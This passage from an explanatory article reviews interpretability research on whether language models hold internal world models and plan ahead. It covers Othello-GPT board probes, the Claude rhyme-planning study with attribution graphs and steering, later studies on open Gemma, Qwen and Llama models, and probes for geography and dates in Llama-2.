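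Another experiment in the same paper gives more support to the idea that the model has an internal board. The researchers trained networks to answer questions about the whole position, such as which colour had more discs. Training them on Othello moves first raised accuracy on that question from 75 to 96 per cent, and on whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half from 86 to 97 per cent. These questions depend on discs all over the board, including many that don't affect the next move, so the network must have learned more than which moves are legal.

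The random-label test was also narrow. Its inputs were 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves, and a random label on one board gives no information about the label on another. The two experiments are compatible if the network has much of the board available but doesn't rely on it by default when learning a new task from only a few examples.

### Illegal chess moves

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), argued that language models lack world models, which he defined as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of things in some part of the world. His main example was chess. Chatbots play the opening reasonably well, he wrote, because their training data contains so many examples of it, but by the middle of the game memory is little help and they start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly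 explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. OpenAI's o3 tried to move a pawn that was shielding its king from check. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3 to play illegally after as few as four moves.

These failures are good evidence that the chatbots could not follow a chess game reliably, but weak evidence about the networks that researchers have probed, which are much smaller and trained on a single game. Marcus called the Othello board the only solid result of its kind and said he knew of none in more complicated games, although Karvonen had published his chess result the year before.

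Even for the chatbots, an illegal move doesn't show what went wrong. A chatbot may have no internal board, have an inaccurate one, or fail to use a good one. A summary of *ChessBench* (2026), written by Claude and posted in July 2026, attributes illegal moves to the lack of an adequate internal board, citing a rise in Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8 to 73 per cent when it was given a list of them. But the model still failed more than a quarter of the time with the list, and choosing a move from a list requires no knowledge of the board, so some of its failures must have had another cause.

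Marcus's argument does count against assuming that a chatbot has a reliable chessboard because a specialised network has one.

### Which definitions does Othello-GPT meet?

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), who had all worked on the first Othello study, offered a definition that researchers could test. It concerns what is inside a network, not how well it performs. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a look-up table, they point out, without having anything worth calling a model of the game. Their definition requires that

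g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In Othello, w is the game and α turns it into a list of moves. The early layers of the network, f₁, turn that list into activations. The function g, which has to be simple, such as a linear probe, reads a board from those activations. The equation holds when the board that g reads matches the true board, φ(w), at least to a good approximation.

To rule out trivial cases, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that an equally simple function must not be able to read the board from the input or from the output. Othello-GPT meets both conditions, because the list of moves doesn't directly show which discs have flipped, and many different boards share the same legal moves. They call a world model "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, as the interventions showed for the board, and "causally complete" if it determines the whole output. Othello-GPT's board is probably not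 causally complete, because late in the game the network sometimes finds the legal moves before it has finished computing the board. They accept that the network combines a world model with brittle heuristics.

They call their criteria relatively weak, and don't require the network to represent how actions change the world. *MetaOthello* overstates the agreement in recent work when it describes that work as converging on a similar definition, in which a world model is a representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) also asks how the internal state changes over time, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term still lacks a precise definition.

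Cao and colleagues looked for the rules in the network's activations. Their linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones, which is unsurprising because the network's output already does that. The probes could also tell apart different kinds of illegal move, such as placing a disc on an occupied square or making a move that only the opponent could make. Predicting legal moves doesn't require this distinction, since every illegal move should get a low probability. But the researchers did not test whether the network uses this information, so it remains unproven that the network has a general rule for updating the board.

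| Definition | Does Othello-GPT, trained on random games, meet it? |
|---|---|
| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg: a simple function can read the state from the activations, and the state affects the output | Yes, though the board does not determine the whole output |
| Vafa and colleagues, 2024: predictions are the same for the same state and differ for different states | Yes, almost perfectly |
| Vafa and colleagues, 2025: the network learns new tasks in terms of the state | Mostly no, though its training helps with questions about the whole board |
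| Mitchell: causal, relevant, abstract and efficient | The board is used and relevant; its abstraction is only partly shown, and its efficiency is not shown |
| Marcus: a persistent, stable and updatable representation | Probably, by his own account of the Othello result |
| A simulator that can work out the effects of any move | Not shown |

The disagreement is now mainly about how general an internal model must be to count as a world model. The mechanism reading of "it just predicts the next word" fails even under the weaker definitions, because the local rules still compute a board that the predictions depend on. Someone who means only that the network hasn't learned Othello in a general way can still cite the neuron whose rule covers one end of row 4 as evidence.

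## How did researchers find Claude choosing a rhyme before writing the line?

Othello-GPT and the chess networks were small experimental models, not chatbots. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), published by the AI company Anthropic in March 2025, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company had released five months earlier. It traced how the model handled tasks ranging from adding two numbers to writing a poem. The poem is the most relevant to the claim that "it just predicts the next word".

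The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When they took the most likely token at each step, the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

### Two ways to reach a rhyme

The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the first line. The model could improvise, writing a plausible line without regard to how it will end and looking for a word that fits the rhyme and the meaning only when it reaches the last word. By then, there may be no good option. Alternatively, it could plan by choosing a rhyme word first and then writing a line that leads up to it.

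A good rhyme doesn't show that a model planned it. A small open model given the same first line ended its own line with "a crunchy habit", but Nainani, Watts and colleagues found no sign that it had planned the rhyme (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025).

Anthropic's researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead", according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the work. They thought they would find two parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme, meeting at the final word. When the account also appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader was shocked that they hadn't expected planning. A member of the team replied that they hadn't ruled out planning in general, but that it hadn't been the obvious explanation for rhymes until they saw the evidence.

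### From the model to a map of one prompt

The researchers wanted to see which internal steps led to a particular word. They built a more readable copy of the model, used it to map the computation on one prompt, and then tested the map on the original model.

Between a transformer's attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, are layers called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, which process the information at each token separately. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLPs using interpretable features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, call this network a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer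 and every later one. Training lowers the sum of two penalties:

loss = error in reproducing the MLP outputs + cost of having many features active

Without the second penalty, the network could use a little of every feature on every token, and nobody could say what any of them represented. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. To label a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly and look at which output tokens it makes more likely.

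The researchers call the model with features in place of the MLPs a replacement model, and it is an imperfect copy of the original. For a smaller research model, the best replacement gave the same top prediction as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. So for each prompt they studied, the researchers added the difference back in as error terms, which they could not interpret, and reused the original model's attention patterns. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute it differently.

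The map of the corrected copy is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The influences on a feature add up to its total input. In a made-up example, if a "rabbit" feature received 3 from a rhyme feature, 2 from an animal feature and −1 from everything else, its input would be 4, and the rhyme feature would have contributed the most to activating it. Researchers start at the output token and trace the strongest influences back towards the prompt.

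Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. A program removes the least important nodes, typically keeping a tenth of the total and losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles, so that several features for "rabbit" become one box in the diagram.

The graph describes the copy, so it is a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues turned groups of features up or down in the original model, much as other researchers changed discs on Othello-GPT's internal board. To suppress a feature, they usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. They gave the most weight to changes in the text the model wrote, because their method of intervening automatically produces some of the predicted effects on other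 features.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

The researchers traced back from the word "rabbit" and found many of the important features at the line break, a separate token between "grab it," and the first word of the second line. If the model had improvised the rhyme, the important features would have been at the end of the second line, where information about rhyme and meaning would have come together.

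In the graph, features active on the "it" of "grab it" activate features for words that rhyme with that sound. These activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. At the end of the second line, the candidate features feed into others that make the model output "rabbit". Other features promote words with an "ab" sound, matching the one in "grab". Nainani and colleagues point out that the two candidates are active six tokens before the model has to predict the rhyme.

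The features themselves represent a word in general, not a plan to use it. For example, the "green" feature that the researchers used in later tests is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. The "rabbit" feature suggests a plan because it is active before the model has written any line about a rabbit, and because it affects what the model writes next. The line break is also a plausible place for a plan, because Lindsey and colleagues often found important information stored on line breaks and punctuation marks.

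To check the location, they went one token at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features, adding the "green" feature, and measuring how likely the model was to end the line with a different word. The change had an effect only at the line break. Jacopin (2026) explains in *Planning or Improvisation?* that an effect confined to the last token before the rhyme would be compatible with improvisation, but an effect at the start of the line is much harder to explain that way.

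Jacopin also notes that this test used a single poem and that the paper doesn't say how strongly the researchers changed the features. That omission matters because a strong enough change just before the rhyme could presumably make the model produce almost any word.

### Changing the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues also checked whether the representation of "rabbit" at the line break affects the words leading up to the rhyme, or only the rhyme itself. They drew a second graph, this time for the word "like" in the middle of the line, and found the same "rabbit" features in it. Those features promoted another group that is active just before comparisons such as "like a", and a comparison is a natural way to link a man's hunger to a rabbit.

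The researchers then changed the features at the line break and had the model rewrite the whole second line, sampling it 500 times in each experiment to estimate how often each final word came up. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model typically ended the line with its other candidate, "habit". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the resulting line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line drops the comparison that "rabbit" required, because hunger can itself be a habit.

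When the researchers injected "green", the model wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but didn't rhyme with "grab it". This is a stronger test than suppression, because "habit" was already a candidate and the model might have used it anyway. Nothing in the prompt suggests "green", and ending the line with it breaks the rhyme.

The rabbit and habit lines both begin "His hunger was", so in this example the planned word visibly affected the wording only from the fourth word on.

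### Twenty-five more poems

Lindsey and colleagues next took a random sample of 25 poems and injected the features for "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. Their table of sample successes covers four poems, whose endings were:

| First line ends in | Original ending | With "green" injected | With "rabbit" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | the peaceful night | verdant green | a lone white rabbit |
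| fall | enchanting us all | wet and green | like a timid hare |
| delight | a bibliophile's might | vibrant and green | bounce like a rabbit |
| Claude | never flawed | helpful and green | chat like a rabbit |

The table counts the poem about rain as a success, although it ended in "hare" when the injected word was "rabbit". This suggests that the feature carries some of the meaning of "rabbit" as well as the word itself. The model may therefore be planning something closer to an idea, which it can express in different words.

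The table also shows that some endings need little preparation. Three of the four "green" lines add the word with "and", even when the subject is a helpful chatbot, and three of the four "rabbit" lines use "like a". Almost any sentence can end in "and green" or "like a rabbit", so a model needs to look only two or three words ahead to write one. The first poem is better evidence of a line built around its ending, since "illuminating the peaceful night" in the original became illuminating a rabbit's path in the new version.

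The 70 per cent figure measures how often the researchers could impose an ending, not how often Claude plans one on its own. Lindsey and colleagues say they found features for planned words in "about half" of the poems they investigated. For the rest, they suggest that the transcoder may have lacked features for the words the model was planning, or that the model may not always plan. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so half is neither a minimum nor a maximum for poems in general.

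### Why the result is more than a decoded word

Other researchers had already found information about later text inside language models, for example by training probes to predict tokens several places ahead or the topic of the next paragraph. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that such results are not enough to show planning. Suppose a model only counts up in twos. A probe could probably predict many future numbers from its activations, but the model needs only the last number to produce the next. The model also may not use the information a probe detects, as with the probes on Othello-GPT.

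The researchers set two conditions for planning. Forward planning requires an internal representation of a later word that causes the model to produce that word. Backward planning requires the same representation to cause the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whichever city came next, so the word "is" gives no evidence of backward planning. In the couplet, the model writes "like" partly because of "rabbit", and drops "like" when the researchers suppress "rabbit". The poem meets both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen describe the Claude study, which Ameisen also worked on, as the only earlier study they review that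 provides causal evidence.

The interventions are evidence that the "rabbit" feature is a plan for what the model will say, though a sceptic could call it only a forecast. Changing the word represented at the line break changes the line, which wouldn't happen if the feature were only a forecast. The model also represented two incompatible endings at once, and it used the second when the researchers suppressed the first.

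After the "green" feature was injected, Claude wrote several other words before putting "green" where the rhyme belonged. If the feature only made "green" more likely at any point, the word should tend to come out immediately, as it did when Jacopin made a similar change in much smaller models. Claude must therefore have combined the injected word with some information about where the line would end, though the published graphs do not show how the model keeps track of that.

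### Planning one token at a time

Claude can plan a rhyme this way while writing one token at a time. At the line break, the model outputs probabilities only for the next token, which in the couplet is "His". But the attention layers can use the activations computed there at every later position, so a representation of "rabbit" computed before "His" can still affect "like" four tokens later and "rabbit" at the end. The model never has to output the plan, and the software that picks each token has no access to it.

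Training on next-token prediction can reward this kind of planning. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, gave a simpler example in a comment that a reader copied into the LessWrong discussion. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To give "An" a higher probability than "A", it helps to know that the next word will begin with a vowel. Similarly, human poets often choose a rhyme early and write the line to lead up to it, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can assign better probabilities to the words in the middle of the line, which lowers its loss.

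That explains why next-token training could produce planning, but the study doesn't show that it did. Lindsey and colleagues examined only the finished Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had also been through post-training, and they list how planning develops during training as an open question. Next-token training doesn't always teach a model to look ahead, even when looking ahead would help. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models, for example, failed to solve the star-shaped puzzles.

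"It just predicts the next word" is therefore still accurate as a description of Claude's output, but it is harder to defend as a description of the mechanism. Surface statistics alone would not explain why Claude represents a word that is not in the prompt, keeps an alternative available, and adjusts the middle of a sentence to suit whichever one remains.

### How much rests on one couplet

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as a biased sample of what the model does and as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their detailed account of planning comes from one couplet, in which the model planned only as far as the end of the next line. They suspect that a complicated plan, unlike a single word, would not have a feature of its own, so the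 model would have to build it by combining features in a way that nobody has yet explained.

Anthropic later repeated the test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different method (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary English and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. On the same couplet, the description of the activations at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and one line read "His hunger was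 like a ferocious mouse".

The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat". The original couplet had also been public for months before Opus 4.6 came out, so the model may have seen it in training. That could explain why the model represented "rabbit" at the line break, but not why the edited description led it to write about a mouse.

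This follow-up shows that the result doesn't depend on one model or one method, but it came from the same company and used the same poem. Maar and colleagues object that outsiders cannot reproduce the original finding, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed and the method is complex. Jacopin adds that the transcoder is proprietary. Other groups have rebuilt the method, though. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that researchers have released open tools for drawing attribution graphs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. Tests of whether such models plan their rhymes have given mixed results.

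## Do other language models plan their rhymes?

Most open language models researchers have tested carry the sound of a rhyme from one line to the next. It is less clear whether they choose the words in between to lead up to the rhyme, as Claude did when it wrote "like" to set up "rabbit". Two studies from early 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions, partly because they tested for planning in different ways.

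### Why a predictable word is not yet a plan

Forward planning determines the later word, and backward planning determines the words that lead up to it, so researchers need to test them separately. Decoding the later word with a probe doesn't test either kind of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen demonstrated this problem using a task that other researchers had treated as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. Before Llama 3 8B had written a word, a probe could predict the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at almost every layer. They then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared less than 10 per cent of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. The model might have stored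 the same information at other tokens too, so this doesn't rule out a plan. But the sentences showed little sign of one, because the words leading up to the animal, as in "a small, curious fox", would have fitted a rabbit just as well.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) requires separate evidence for each of three claims: that a model contains information about the future, that it computes this information in advance, and that it uses it.

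### Do models prepare for later tokens at all?

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, published a year before the Claude study, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked why a model's activations at one token help it with later ones. The model might compute something it doesn't need yet, which they called pre-caching. Or the features that help it predict the next token might also happen to help later, which they called breadcrumbs.

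To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models. In ordinary training, an error in predicting the twentieth token can change how the model processes the fifth, because the later prediction draws on the earlier activations. Myopic training blocks that change. The model can still use the fifth token's activations to predict the twentieth, but it isn't trained to prepare anything there for that prediction.

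Myopic training made GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters (another name for weights), modestly worse at prediction. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11 per cent less probability. A version that could not look back at earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier text came from breadcrumbs. However, on an artificial task that required computing values ahead of time, ordinary training worked well and myopic training did little better than always answering zero. Wu and colleagues also found that the gap on ordinary text grew with model size in the Pythia family of models, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters.

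*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a much larger gap between ordinary and myopic training in tiny models trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the myopic models typically gave the correct token less than half as much probability. They still learned simple grammar about as well as the ordinary models. The paper also found that training signals from later moves help explain why Othello networks represent even squares that don't affect the next move, though they represent those squares less accurately than the others.

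But when Rofin and colleagues examined Gemma 2 2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, the results favoured the breadcrumbs explanation. Features that mainly affected the next token contributed more to predicting up to five tokens ahead than features that mainly affected later tokens. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that activations in small models trained on artificial data carried information mostly about the next few tokens when the task was to follow a grammar, but about much later tokens when it was to find a path. Rhyme is a good place to look for planning because the first line fixes the sound of a word that the model won't write until the end of the second.

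### Steering 23 models towards a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues wanted a test simple enough to run on many models. They chose 23 open Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light" or "cake". For each rhyme family, they collected 105 first lines, mostly written by Claude, and used 85 to build the intervention and 20 to test it.

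Suppose they wanted a model to switch from rhymes with "light" to rhymes with "cake". They ran it on the first lines for each rhyme, averaged the activations at one chosen token near the end of the line, and computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "cake" lines − average for "light" lines)

They then added this vector to the activations at that one token of a new "light" line and let the model write the second line as usual. Averaging should remove most of what is specific to a single line, such as its subject, and keep what the lines for each rhyme share.

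The steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, except for a couple of the weakest models. The middle of the line often changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether such changes lead up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. With the first line gone, only the wording of the second line could make the model favor the right rhyme. For every model, the filled-in word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other families appeared. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary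 lines led to their own.

The researchers found a similar pattern in short answers. Steering from "an eye" towards "a heart" shifted the choice of article as well as the noun in all 23 models. In a more complicated test, Gemma 3 27B was asked how many keys remained after some were lost. For one question whose answer was 3, steering made it write "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. When the researchers typed "is" into the answer without steering, the model never wrote "1". So the steering had changed the number directly, not only through the verb.

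Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. This conclusion depends on a generous definition of forward planning, which requires only that the model represent some property of the later word, such as its sound. When they tried to steer models to end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, the probability of the intended word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. In Claude, by contrast, researchers found plans for specific words.

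The result may also partly reflect meaning rather than sound. "Night", "light" and "bright" rhyme, but they also share a subject, so the average of lines ending in them may carry the idea of light as well as the sound. That idea alone could lead a model to write "bathed in a golden" and then "light", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the ten families include sets of words with no obvious subject in common, such as those that rhyme with "ship".

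### Planning "an accountant" but not a couplet

Hanna and Ameisen examined fewer models in more detail. They drew attribution graphs for five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and checked the answers of a sixth with 32 billion. In one task, a model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the article depends on the noun after it, as it did in "an astronomer".

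Only the models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. The two smallest always wrote "a", and those in between improved with size. The smaller models made this mistake even though they could find the answer. In a similar counting task, they could do the subtraction but wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

The graphs for the 14-billion model contained features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" more likely. The interventions hardly affected answers that needed "a", which is more common and so needs less promotion from these features. To check whether the features for "accountant" promoted the token "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all the other features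 held fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the planned word worked mostly through other features, some of which represent the choice between "a" and "an". This satisfies both conditions for planning, though the plan covers only two words.

The researchers then gave the models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent of them with an exact rhyme. To change the rhyme, the researchers found features for sounds at the end of the first line, reversed them, and strengthened the features for a different sound. The larger models reached the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so the features help to determine the last word. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the intervention also changed the middle of the line more than ordinary random sampling did.

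But the new wording didn't make the model any more likely to produce the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen took the line the model had originally written and the line it wrote under steering, and removed the last word of each. They kept the opening line in place, steered the model towards the new rhyme in both cases, and had it supply the missing word. If the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original line, but it didn't.

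The attribution graphs suggest how a model can rhyme without much planning. How the second line will end has little effect on how Qwen-3 starts it. Near the end of the line, features that represent that position become active and make the model attend to the end of the first line. The model then copies the rhyme sound and picks a word that fits. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When the researchers reversed the features, the models mostly failed to rhyme.

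There were signs of planning over shorter distances. A few graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model contained a feature for "night" that was active before "in the night", a phrase that needs some preparation. When the researchers strengthened such features in ordinary prose, the model sometimes adapted its wording to suit the chosen word, as in "had a recurring dream". But only about 10 per cent of its outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the wording to it.

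### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies had a model refill the last word of a line, but under different conditions.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| How they changed the rhyme | Added the average difference between two rhyme families at one token | Reversed the features for the old sound and strengthened those for the new one |
| What the model could see when refilling the word | The second line only | Both lines |
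| Steering while refilling | Off | On |
| Comparison | How often other rhymes appeared by chance | The original second line under the same steering |
| Result | Wording favours the intended rhyme in all 23 models | Steered wording favours the new rhyme no more than the original wording |

Both results can be right. With the first line removed, even a slight tendency in the wording can raise the rate above chance. With the first line present and the steering on, the model can get the rhyme by looking back at the last moment, and the words in between may make little difference. Maar and colleagues asked whether the line contains any preparation for the rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen asked whether that preparation helps the model when it can also look back.

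The interventions differ as well. Maar and colleagues steered with an average difference, which captures everything that separates two sets of lines, including things nobody has identified. They also used whichever layer and token worked best for each model. Hanna and Ameisen selected features by a rule that, by their own account, missed many relevant ones. Their steering might have been strong enough to change the last word but too incomplete to set off backward planning. Differences between model families can't be the whole explanation, because Maar and colleagues also reported backward planning in Qwen3 models.

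*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), a later study of larger models, helps to explain what steering at the end of the first line shows. It covers 14 models from the same three families, up to Llama 3.1 70B. Ma and Rui compared the last word of the first line with the line break after it, as places where the model might keep the rhyme. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break, and did so better in the largest models. Ma and Rui then swapped in activations from a line with a different ending. In one test, they replaced the activations for a line ending in "fright" with those for the same line ending in "fear", and the model went on to write "and hoped that someone would appear".

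This worked at the last word in nearly every model beyond the smallest, but at the line break it worked only in Gemma 3 27B, which switched to the new rhyme 67 per cent of the time. No other model did so more than 7 per cent of the time. Most of the models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it, and kept attending to the rhyme word instead. In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads copied the rhyme from the last word to the line break about halfway through the layers. Changing only what those heads copied produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time.

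This weakens some of the evidence for forward planning. In the early layers, the activations at the word "fright" mostly represent "fright", so replacing them with those for "fear" is much like changing the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should then rhyme with "fear", whether it plans ahead or chooses the rhyme only at the last word. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering worked at the last word in every model, usually in the lower layers, but had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. These two models are the most similar to Claude, in which the researchers found candidate words at the line break. For the others, the case for planning depends mainly on whether the middle of the line leads up to the rhyme, which Ma and Rui did not test. Their causal results come from only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

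An experiment to settle the disagreement could start with a single Qwen3 model. The model would write second lines under each kind of steering, then fill in the last word of every line again, once with the first line and the steering in place and once without either. If lines written with the average difference led to the new rhyme in both cases, the features that Hanna and Ameisen used were probably too incomplete. If those lines led to it only when the first line was missing, the wording contains some preparation for the rhyme that the model doesn't need.

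The experiment would also have to separate sound from meaning. One way would be to steer the model from lines ending in "glow" towards lines ending in "light", since the two words are close in meaning but don't rhyme. If the new wording still led to words that rhyme with "light", including ones with unrelated meanings such as "kite", the model would be preparing for a sound.

Researchers could run the same tests on Gemma 3 27B while blocking later tokens from attending to the last word, so that the rhyme could come only from the line break. In a partial version of this experiment, Maar and colleagues found that the model still rhymed and planned well when they blocked either the last word or the line break. It failed only when they blocked both. The plan therefore doesn't depend on a single location, so a test that changes only one could underestimate how much the model plans.

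### Planning in code and the effect of training

A model may also plan in one task and improvise in another. Nainani and colleagues, who found that Gemma 2 2B improvised its rhyme for "grab it", ran the same search on 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They looked for a feature that represented a later token and then suppressed it. They counted a problem as planning only if suppressing the feature changed the next token and at least one token in between, and removed the later token from the output. They classified 13 problems as planning and 11 as improvisation, and put the other 36 in neither group.

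In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which has index 1 in the programming language Python. A feature for "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never gave the instruction to sort by the second item. The comma makes sense only if more instructions follow, so this looks like backward planning. However, changing the next token may change everything after it, so the missing "1" could result from the closed bracket rather than from a lost plan. This makes the result weaker evidence than an intervention that puts a new word in a predictable place.

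Comparing two versions of the model gives some idea of where planning comes from. Before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It often planned, but for the wrong thing. In one case it planned for both the correct formula and an incorrect one, and suppressing the incorrect plan led it to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists. The numbers are small, and because the researchers chose only problems that the tuned version could solve, the earlier version could not have scored higher. In poetry, Maar and colleagues also found that tuned models generally rhymed better and showed stronger signs of planning.

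Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the planned word and also learn how to prepare for it, and preparing for "an accountant" has little in common with preparing for a rhyme. Ordinary training does little to encourage this, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" is penalized only for that token and then continues from the correct "an". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistake, so this kind of training may encourage planning more. None of these studies tested that explanation by training the same model both ways and comparing its couplets.

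## What else has been found inside models trained on ordinary text?

Othello-GPT's input was a list of squares, so it had to work out the board for itself, whereas ordinary text already describes the world. Writers mention Paris with Brussels more often than with Lima, for example, and a model could learn rough geography by doing little more than counting which words appear together. A match between a language model's activations and the world therefore means little unless it goes beyond what those counts would produce, or the model uses the matching information.

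### A map of the world in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta that range from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through each model and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of each name. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and trained other probes to predict dates, such as the year a historical figure died.

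Each probe's score is its R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. On names not used to train them, the probes for the largest model scored 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for New York City.

The probe, rather than the model, could have produced much of this map. Even if the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country lies and put every city at the centre of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. These probes were less accurate on the missing country, but still much better than chance. They tended to get its direction from the other countries right but its position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak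 evidence that the model itself arranges places in space.

They also made small interventions on individual neurons. One neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model tracked release dates, and setting it to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Switching off a neuron that tracked location worsened predictions most where the next word depended on geography, such as "Europe" after "one of the oldest cities in". So the model uses some of this information. But the researchers did not change the model's representation of a city's location and check whether its answers about distances changed, and they wrote that they "conjecture, but do not show" that the representations belong to a fuller causal model.

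Tegmark was less cautious on Twitter, where he wrote that language models "aren't mere stochastic parrots" and that Llama-2 contains a detailed model of the world, "quite literally". Marcus replied in *muddles about models*, accepting the measurements but not the conclusion. He pointed out that Dallas and Austin often appear in sentences about Texas, and that researchers had been recovering rough geography from word statistics since at least 2009. The map also put dozens of cities in the Atlantic.

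Marcus quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who proposed asking the model for the distance between a misplaced city and a correctly placed one. Davis bet that the answer would not reflect the error, which would suggest that the model doesn't use the map. However, the probe could have caused the error. Davis also complained that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the two ends meet. The probe could also explain this. Gurnee and Tegmark trained it to output longitude as a single number on that scale, so the line is little evidence of how the model represents longitude.

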